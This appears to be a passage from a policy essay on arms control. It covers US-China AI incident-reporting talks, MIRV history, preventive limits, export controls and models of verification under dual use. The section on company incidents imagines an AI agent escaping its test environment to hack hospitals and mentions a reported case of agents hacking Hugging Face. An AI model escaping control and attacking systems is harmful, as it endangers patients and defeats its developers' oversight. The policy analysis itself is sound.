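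A return is also weak evidence that a country has no weapons programme, because nobody has the job of checking it. The Soviet Union filed returns from the first round while its secret germ weapons programme was still running. Russia admitted to an offensive programme in its return for 1992, but only after defectors had exposed it and Yeltsin had decided to acknowledge it.

Returns are still modestly useful. When a country builds a new high-security laboratory, its return gives neighbours an innocent explanation that they can compare with published research and with what foreign scientists see on visits. A false return also leaves a written statement that other governments can quote later.

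### The United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

Both sides gave up very little by making the promise. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon by itself. The harder cases come earlier in the process, where software may sort warnings, rank threats and draft the options a president chooses from. Daryl Kimball warned in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of the plans as well as the decisions. He quoted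 the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. A military could use AI in all these ways and still keep the 2024 promise, as long as a person gave the order.

During trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, a system for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out American export controls on AI chips. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

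Xi then made a state visit to Washington, at the end of which the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for it, and says that the next exchange will happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November 2026". The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also says that AI "must be kept under human control", which the quoted American text does not include.

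It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. But there is no clear public record of a separate session of the dialogue, and on 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. The leaders' talk may have been the exchange, officials may have met without announcing it, or the exchange may have been postponed.

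Bessent did announce a result from Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also says that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first rule would seem to forbid a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically, while the second would let a commander order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Until the two governments publish a common text, it will be unclear which rule, if either, they accepted.

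In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) prefers to judge the September measures as confidence-building measures and argues that they are not arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

She describes the measures correctly, but her conclusion depends on how arms control is defined. Under Schelling and Halperin's broad definition, an incident channel is arms control if it makes war less likely. Verification is also a poor test of what counts, since most people would call the Biological Weapons Convention arms control even though it has no inspectors. Her stronger point is that neither country has to give up anything. The Shenzhen understanding would be different if it is real, because a duty to keep humans involved restricts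 what an army may do.

### An incident that begins inside a company

The 1963 hotline connected the two governments that owned the missiles, but with AI, a company's employees are most likely to notice an incident first. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and starts breaking into hospital computers in China. The company's engineers tell their managers and lawyers, who may not tell the government. If they do, an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and then someone has to contact Beijing.

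The warning could stop at any of these points. The company may stay silent because it fears lawsuits or hopes to fix the problem before anyone finds out. The government may not want to tell a rival that an American model can do such things. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

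Bessent has been clearer about blame. When asked about a case in which AI agents went out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible, not "a bunch of agents", as Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports in Chinese. His answer assigns responsibility for an incident but doesn't identify whom OpenAI should call about one.

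Governments have solved a version of this problem before. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread across borders. It covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of private companies under its jurisdiction. This works because nuclear plants are licensed and must report to regulators. It also helps that a government that stays silent will probably be found out, as the Soviet Union was.

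AI is harder on both counts. A runaway agent leaves no radioactive cloud, and its attack may look like ordinary hacking. If China traced the hospital break-ins to American servers, it might well conclude that the US government had ordered them. The channel is supposed to prevent this kind of misreading. But a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a company's agent, so a denial alone would not be very convincing. It would be better for the US government to send the company's logs or help shut the agent down, but it would need the company's help to do either.

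China has the same problem, but the obstacles are different. Its rules already require network operators to report serious security incidents to the authorities within hours, so the Chinese government might learn of an incident sooner than the US government would. But it might not then tell a foreign rival.

Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring companies into the arrangement earlier, when there is still time to prevent an incident. Perry World House adds that private ownership helps here because companies' testing methods and standards are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme.

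### Whether such measures lead to real limits

Supporters of confidence-building measures often describe them as a first step towards limits. The hotline agreement is weak evidence for this, even though the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed it by less than two months. Governments had been negotiating on nuclear tests since 1958, and the missile crisis more plausibly led to both agreements.

The Stockholm Document is a better case. The Soviet Union had long treated inspections on its soil as spying, but at Stockholm it accepted them for the first time in a European security agreement, with no right of refusal. In August 1987 American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk. That December, Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which required far more intrusive inspections, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe followed in 1990. Gorbachev was willing to accept limits for other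 reasons, so the Stockholm Document doesn't fully explain these treaties. But it let both armies try inspections when little was at stake, before they relied on them to verify that missiles had been destroyed.

The United States and Russia have agreed on confidence-building measures for computer warfare, but not on a treaty limiting their cyber weapons. Russia began asking the United Nations for rules on "information weapons" in 1998 and at times wanted a treaty, while the United States preferred voluntary norms and better communication. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to exchange technical warnings, send notices through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications, and set up a telephone line for serious incidents. The Obama administration used the arrangement in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

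The measures did not necessarily prevent a treaty. The United States doubted that Russia would comply with one, and Perkovich's point that nobody could verify such limits also applied in 2013. But the measures gave a government that opposed limits something else to offer.

The two cases seem to differ in whether both sides already wanted limits. By 1986 both sides had been negotiating over missiles in Europe for years, and Stockholm helped with a practical obstacle. On cyber weapons, one side rejected limits in principle. The American position on AI is closer to the cyber case. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, also says American companies must keep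 their lead over China.

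## Why states resist limits on new capabilities

Governments seldom agree to limit a capability while it is new. The usual explanation has four premises:

- Nobody knows yet what the capability is worth, so a state that gives it up may be giving up a lot.
- The state that is ahead hopes to stay ahead.
- The state that is behind suspects that a limit would make its inferiority permanent.
- The two sides have no agreed unit of account, so they can't write down what they would be limiting.

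If all four premises are true, at least one side will refuse limits until the technology is mature, and by then armies will depend on it. Each is often true, but states have found ways around all of them.

### The value of waiting

Suppose Norland is offered a ban on a new capability. With probability 0.3 the capability would be worth +10 to Norland. With probability 0.7 it would be worth −5, perhaps because rivals would copy it and everyone would end up less safe. A ban is worth 0. If Norland never accepts a ban, it can expect

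0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5

so banning now is better. But Norland could also develop the capability until it learns which case it is in, and then agree to a ban only if the capability turns out to be harmful. If the ban is certain to be available later, waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. A government can therefore believe that a capability will probably do harm and still be right to refuse a ban today.

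The catch is that the ban may no longer be attainable. If q is the chance that it still is, waiting is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (1 − q) × (−5) = 3.5q − 0.5

Waiting is worth more than zero only if q is more than 1/7, or about 14 percent. It is worth 1.25 when q is 50 percent and −0.15 when q is 10 percent.

The 14 percent threshold is low because the harm is modest. If the bad outcome were −50 instead of −5, waiting would beat an immediate ban only if the chance of a later ban were above about 91 percent. The calculation also favors waiting by assuming that Norland finds out about the harm before suffering any of it.

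A flexible agreement can keep most of the value of waiting. Norland could accept a five-year ban, let it lapse if the capability looks valuable, and try to renew it if not. The same formula applies, minus some loss from the delay, but q is now the chance of renewal. That chance should be higher, because nobody has built the capability yet and no shipyard depends on it. Treaties can also allow amendments or set up a commission to discuss new weapons. Péczeli (2024) notes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that under New START, either side could raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in such a commission. Flexibility helps less when nobody can judge a capability without testing it, since a strict ban would forbid the tests.

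Uncertainty can't fully explain why states resist limits, because they also fail to limit technologies they understand well. Armies have moved by truck for more than a century and know what trucks are good for, but no arms control agreement caps motor vehicles in general.

### Leaders and followers

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused because the freeze would have preserved the American lead, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives. The Soviets also rejected the inspections the Americans wanted. By the time they were ready to negotiate seriously, in the late 1960s, they had nearly caught up.

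Limits seem easiest to agree on when states are equally matched. But a state is rarely ahead in everything, so two unequal states may be able to trade limits, each accepting one where it leads. Péczeli notes that Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces faster than the United States, which leads in making advanced computer chips. In 1969 the United States was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile, while the Soviet Union was building missiles much faster. Some American officials wanted to trade limits on the first for limits on the second.

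### Multiple-warhead missiles

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. This makes a first strike more tempting. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left. With ten warheads per missile, it can aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos using only 20 missiles, and keep 80 in reserve.

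Lyndon Johnson authorized the American programme in January 1965, as a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add firepower. The first flight test came on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and arms talks planned for that autumn never began.

The delay mattered because a MIRV ban was easiest to check at the testing stage. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. A ban therefore had to come before either side had tested MIRVs enough to deploy them. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following year.

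In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed to "stop where we are". The United States and the Soviet Union would freeze their launchers and give up MIRVs and missile defences. Smith warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Richard Nixon forbade him to put the plan to the Soviets. Meanwhile, the CIA had found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. Kieninger reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw this as a "massive problem" because it strengthened the case for a MIRV ban, which he was trying to prevent.

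In a March 1970 State Department memo, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) forecast that without a MIRV ban, the United States would pull ahead in the early 1970s. Later in the decade, the Soviets would be able to exploit their largest missile, which could carry seven times the payload of a Minuteman. They might have up to 4,600 warheads by 1980, about 3,300 of them able to destroy hardened silos. Spiers recommended keeping a ban open as an option and verifying it by monitoring flight tests. But he acknowledged that the Soviets might not accept a test ban that stopped them from catching up, since the United States had already tested enough to deploy some MIRVs without further flights.

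At the talks in Vienna that April, each side made an offer that suited its own position.

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Under the American offer, the United States could legally have stockpiled thousands of tested MIRVs while the Soviet Union could not have tested one. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress and be rejected in Moscow. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, gives a similar account in GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff* (1986). He said that the delegation asked to add a ban on production, and that Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though that would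 have left the United States ahead.

That is only what some officials expected their superiors to do. The Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs at the exploratory talks in 1969 either, and Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) argues that hard-liners in both capitals wanted the weapon. The White House avoided finding out whether a ban was attainable, and this remains unclear.

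The United States deployed its first MIRVs on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. SALT I then capped launchers but did not limit MIRVs. In briefing notes reproduced in *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), the administration presented this as an advantage, "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". Kissinger's deputy estimated that the permitted missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads for the United States and 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

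The American lead in MIRVs lasted about four years. The Soviet Union began testing them in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. In a memo in the spring of 1973 (in *SALT MIRV Limitations*), Kissinger warned Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. Nixon approved a proposal to freeze MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with 350 and the Soviet Union with none. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Leonid Brezhnev flatly rejected the proposal in May.

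In November 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed that each could have 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. The American plans that Kissinger had described the year before came to 1,046, not counting the new Trident submarine missile. The ceiling was therefore well above what the United States had been planning to build when the Soviet Union had no missiles with MIRVs.

### Whether it was a mistake

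On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." His aide William Hyland later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and said it had harmed American security. But Hyland doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, defended the decision by arguing that MIRVs were cheap, that they would leave more warheads to retaliate with after an attack, and that Congress was hostile to spending on anything bigger. Kissinger gave similar reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, saying that the Soviets were building missiles quickly and that MIRVs were the one funded programme that could offset them. He also doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and said that the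 Soviets had ignored hints about a ban.

Some scholars go further and argue that the competition was rational. The political scientist Brendan Green, whose book is discussed in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, thinks that a nuclear stalemate is more fragile than most theorists believed, so even a temporary advantage can reassure allies and strain an opponent's budget. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) maintains that other states did not match American nuclear restraint. If so, a state loses less by refusing a limit than it appears to. This is a reasonable objection to unilateral restraint, but a weaker one to a mutual ban on flight tests, because each side could have monitored the other's compliance.

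Kissinger's regret is hard to take at face value, since the State Department had spelled out the implications in 1970. The White House seems to have understood what would follow and preferred a few years of advantage. In the calculation above, it had good information about the harm but worried too little about how quickly q was falling, even though American testing was making a ban harder to get.

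The size of the harm is also disputed. Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the Soviet build-up did not really make American forces vulnerable. But he also says that the United States launched its own massive build-up in the late 1970s and early 1980s largely in response, so the fear led to heavy military spending even if it was mistaken. A treaty signed in 1993 would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

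### Limits agreed early

Preventive arms control worked in some other cases, at least for a time. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". A committee had favoured a permanent ban, but the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons of the time drifted with the wind and dropped bombs on whoever was underneath, but that a steerable balloon might hit the right target and shorten a battle. Nobody yet knew whether one could be built, so he wanted a temporary ban while governments waited to find out.

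The first Zeppelin flew in 1900 and the Wright brothers' aeroplane in 1903. The ban let states reconsider after five years, as Crozier wanted, but by then several of them wanted bombers. Britain and the United States signed a renewal at a second conference in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and Zeppelins were bombing Belgium by August 1914.

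The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and reserves the moon for peaceful purposes. It has no inspections, but American officials thought their own intelligence could spot a Soviet programme to put bombs in orbit. Both countries gave up fairly little, since a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, while a missile in a silo is always ready. The treaty also allows missiles to fly through space. The Soviet Union stretched the wording by deploying a missile that could put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circle. The United States did not call this a violation. Since 2024 Washington has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to be placed in orbit for use against satellites, which Russia denies. An anti-satellite weapon would be more tempting than the orbital bombs of the 1960s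 because armies now rely so heavily on satellites.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, at first to two sites per country. It banned the development and testing of any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The negotiators knew that lasers or something else might one day replace interceptor missiles, so they added an agreed statement that the parties would discuss how to limit defences "based on other physical principles" if anyone created them.

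Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based missile defence in 1983. Two years later, his administration announced that the clause permitted testing such systems in space, as long as they used new physical principles. Several of the treaty's negotiators and many senators disagreed. Congress withheld money for tests that the older reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration returned to that reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 it announced a missile defence that is meant to include interceptors in orbit.

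In 1995 governments banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had used them widely, but the United States was developing one and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. The ban does not cover the lasers that armies need for measuring distance and guiding bombs, even if these blind someone by accident. The ban was probably easier to agree on because armies can usually shoot a soldier who is close enough to blind.

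| Early limit | Military value when signed | What happened to that value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balloon ban (1899) | Low | Rose quickly | Several major powers did not renew it |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Low | Stayed low for bombs aimed at the ground | In force |
| ABM Treaty's clause on new technologies (1972) | Unknown | Rose in American eyes | Lasted 30 years |
| Blinding-laser ban (1995) | Modest | Stayed modest | In force |

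In all four cases, negotiators set limits before any state had many of the weapons, and they did not restrict a more useful alternative. The two limits still in force cover weapons that armies never much wanted, so it is hard to tell how much they restrained anyone, as with the ban on weapons in Antarctica. These limits may still have helped, because states build even poor weapons when they fear that a rival is building them, and a ban reduces that fear. But the ABM clause is much better evidence that an early limit can restrain a state, because it obstructed a programme that an American president strongly wanted.

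### Lists that go out of date

Negotiators can often work around the lack of an agreed unit. The Washington conference of 1922 defined standard displacement, a measure of ship size that no navy had used before. SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with hidden warheads by treating every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. It is harder to write a definition that will still fit the technology in ten years.

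Much of arms control depends on control lists, which name the goods and technologies that governments agree not to export freely. Diplomats and technical experts have to agree on each entry, and Nelson argues in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (2022) that inventions now arrive faster than they can agree. Many new items are also digital. A customs officer can stop a crate of centrifuge parts, but a design file for printing the parts can leave the country by email. As these files and the machines that print from them spread, more states can keep the means to make a weapon without making one.

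Export controls have lagged behind technology before. Countries that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, but they did not update their control list for dual-use goods until the early 1990s. By then, uncontrolled equipment had helped at least one state's nuclear programme.

Updating a list early has its own risks. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computer networks to their control list, to keep it from governments that spy on their citizens. But the proposed controls were so broad that they covered ordinary security tools. Companies protested that the controls would stop them from sharing warnings about attacks or paying foreign researchers to find flaws in their products. The US government had to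 renegotiate the controls.

The members acted fairly quickly but wrote a bad definition, because attackers and defenders use much the same software. Nelson nevertheless counts this among the failures to keep pace. Her remedies include faster updates, continuous advice from industry, more communication between the groups that keep lists, and a focus on threats instead of particular technologies. A focus on threats would resemble the general-purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it would also need a list so that exporters know which machines require a licence.

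Disagreement among members can be a bigger barrier to new limits than the other obstacles. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions to its control lists. Since the invasion of Ukraine, several Western governments have therefore put items such as quantum computers on their own national lists instead.

### Managing competition without limiting development

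Péczeli thinks governments should mostly stop trying to limit the development of new technologies. The great powers expect large benefits from them and won't agree to broad bans on things that also have civilian uses. Many of the capabilities can't be counted, and satellites and inspectors would be of little use in checking compliance. She proposes "guardrails" against the most dangerous applications, usually as political commitments that governments can revise when the technology changes.

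Rules about behaviour avoid the objection that a state might be giving up something valuable, because each state can go on developing whatever it likes. For instance, the United States, Russia and China could promise not to launch cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems. They could also agree to keep their satellites a minimum distance from the high-altitude satellites that warn of a missile attack. Péczeli cites a proposal for 700 kilometres, which would give the owner some time to react if another satellite came closer.

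She makes two main exceptions. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed, can still be counted, so a treaty could cap them. For missile defence, she suggests that the United States and Russia tell each other how many interceptors they intend to deploy over ten years, and where, and give perhaps three years' notice of any change. She also recommends writing down restraint that states have already chosen, such as the American decision not to build nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons, which is consistent with the early limits that lasted.

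The pledge on nuclear command systems is the weakest of these ideas. Péczeli admits that compliance would be difficult to verify and suggests deterring violations by threatening to respond in kind. But that response would be an attack on the other side's nuclear command, which the pledge is meant to prevent.

Her approach works best where the danger comes from what a state does with a technology. Satellites are harmless to one another at a distance, so a rule that keeps them apart removes much of the risk. MIRVs were dangerous even when idle, because each side knew what the other's missiles could do in a first strike. A guardrail for MIRVs would have amounted to a promise not to fire first, and neither side would have relied on that promise to protect its missiles.

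## Why civilian use makes compliance hard to check

A government can prove that it is keeping to a limit by letting in inspectors, but the inspection may also weaken its security by revealing secrets. This is called the transparency-security trade-off. For example, an officer who visits a naval yard to count Lampreys also learns which other ships are in dock and where the guards stand. Civilian use makes the trade-off worse because, once energy companies buy the Lamprey's hull to inspect pipelines, inspectors counting the navy's boats have to visit the companies' yards as well.

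### Deals without inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states run arms races when both sides could save a great deal of money by settling on whatever the race would have won them. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole answer, because a state could remove that fear by opening itself to inspection.

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, only one of which might arm. Say that Norland and Sudland are arguing over a fishing ground, and only Sudland might arm. Each year Norland offers Sudland a share of the catch. If Sudland refuses, a conflict follows. If it accepts, it then decides whether to build up its forces in secret. A year of building costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, both sides know at once, and Norland has to offer more from then on. Norland can also act first, with an attack, sanctions or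 a build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these as one kind of costly conflict.

Under a deal, Norland offers a more generous share for as long as it sees no sign that Sudland is arming. If it catches Sudland, the generosity stops. Without inspectors, such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

- τ is the chance that Norland's own intelligence detects a year of secret arming.
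- λ is the chance that a year of arming succeeds.
- k is what a year of arming costs Sudland.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together save by avoiding the conflict.
- G is what Sudland gains if it arms successfully, compared with having no deal.
- δ is the discount factor, meaning what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the most that Sudland can lose by cheating. Sudland loses the surplus if its arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and Norland notices anyway.

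Take δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 1. If G is 4, the condition becomes

0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.62

so Norland must have at least a 61 percent chance of detecting the cheating. If G is 2, the right side falls to 0.26 and an 11 percent chance is enough.

G is usually larger under a ban than under a cap, because hidden weapons matter more when none are allowed. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a country limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one limited to zero. With these numbers, satellites that miss most cheating would be enough for Norland to enforce a cap on Lampreys, but not a ban.

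Civilian use lowers τ, because a yard full of hulls looks the same whether a navy or a civilian customer ordered them. It also raises λ, because a company that already builds the hull can add torpedoes quickly. The table gives the chance of detection that Norland needs.

| | Ban (G = 4) | Cap (G = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arming succeeds 20 percent of the time | 61 percent | 11 percent |
| Arming succeeds 30 percent of the time | Over 100 percent, so impossible | 27 percent |

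Norland could avoid the impossible case by checking more often. Coe and Vaynman assume that the periods in their model are short, so a cheater gets only a little way before the next check. They show that if inspectors learned only whether Sudland was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however much Sudland stood to gain by cheating. This result depends heavily on the assumption of short periods, which is reasonable for battleships, since they take years to build, but much less so for civilian goods that a state can convert in days.

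### What the inspectors may learn

If Norland's own intelligence isn't good enough, Sudland can let inspectors in. Inspections raise τ, but they may also help Norland in a conflict, so the deal has to meet a second condition.

The same numbers can illustrate it. At this discount rate, a fishing ground that yields 1 a year is worth 10 in total. Suppose that without a deal Norland can expect 6 and Sudland 3, with 1 lost in the conflict. Suppose also that Sudland could expect 7 if it armed successfully, which makes G equal to 4. If W is what Norland could expect from a conflict in which it used what its inspectors had learned, the second condition is

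1 + 0.9W − 0.1 + 0.9(0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3) ≤ 10

The first 1 is the current year's catch, which the two sides have already divided. The term with W is what Norland could get by breaking the deal, and the rest is what Sudland could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If these add up to more than 10, no division of the catch will keep both sides in the deal.

Here W can be at most about 6.3. The inspectors must therefore have at least a 61 percent chance of catching Sudland, while improving Norland's prospects in a conflict by no more than about 5 percent. This may be easy if the Lampreys are in a yard of their own, but it may be impossible if they share a yard with Sudland's missile submarines.

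A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that without a deal, Sudland would stay closed even though everybody knows it is arming, because it doesn't want to help Norland win. They get similar results when both states can arm and inspect each other.

How severe the trade-off is depends on what negotiators choose to limit. A plant that enriches uranium is large, and a country usually has few of them. Turning the uranium into a bomb takes less space, and the work can look like ordinary explosives testing at a military base. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but had no routine access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman argue that this gap was justified because visits to the bases could also have given the United States targets for a future war.

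Iran had reason to worry that inspections could help an enemy choose targets. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that international inspectors had visited for years, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The plants were already well known from satellite images, so the inspections may not have helped the attackers much. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors is likely to remember the bombing.

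A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. In Iraq, trust that inspectors would keep information secret broke down.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein still obstructed the inspectors, mostly at his palaces and his Special Security Office. The inspectors needed to visit that office because it was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam.

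The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while weapons inspectors were working in Iraq. According to research by Gregory Koblentz that Coe and Vaynman draw on, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction of the inspections as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

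Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The evidence better supports their claim about inspections than their claim about the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered presidential sites and found no weapons stockpiles, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. It had declared Saddam's removal its policy in 1998, and even perfect inspections might not have satisfied it, because it wanted him gone for other reasons.

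Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They could not do the same for aircraft and armies. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men quickly. France wanted inspections. Britain opposed them, partly because inspectors would have revealed how little it could do to keep its promise to help defend France against Germany. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

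Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided the problem of dual use by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any lorry on the road would then have proved a violation, but their economies would have had to do without lorries.

During the Cold War, governments on both sides wrote openly about the trade-off. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA compared, field by field, what each side would learn from mutual inspections. It judged that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research, while the United States would gain more general information because Soviet society was so closed. The Soviet Union long refused inspectors at home but accepted them in 1959 in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see rather than to inspection in principle. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections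 at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own plants, and the two sides agreed on narrower inspections.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases are not obscure, but it doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused. The trade-off arose in some negotiations within each arms race, but much of the money was spent on things that nobody was offering to limit, and other obstacles prevented limits on some of the rest.

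### Two measures of dual use

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use does little to distinguish it from others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two measures instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Observers judge it by the technology's physical features, how its makers develop it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more access to be sure that nobody is cheating.

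Integration is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and its economy, measured by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to come across many other secrets.

The two measures give four combinations.

| | Niche | Widely used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Limits possible with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, tanks |
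| Hard to distinguish | Limits possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or warships, so many states have accepted inspections. Other technologies fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a rival would need so much access to detect cheating that it would also learn too much about the country's military. They expect AI to become one of these technologies.

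Allied inspections in Germany after 1919 illustrate the problem of low distinguishability. Inspectors had to separate machines that could only make weapons from general-purpose machines, in a country with about 7,000 relevant factories. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery while claiming to make railway equipment. The inspectors had to make repeated unannounced visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war.

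Vaynman and Volpe apply the grid to 24 technologies. Five changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes in total. Rockets and space technology changed in opposite directions around 1970, and a negotiation over each of them failed.

### The missile freeze of 1964

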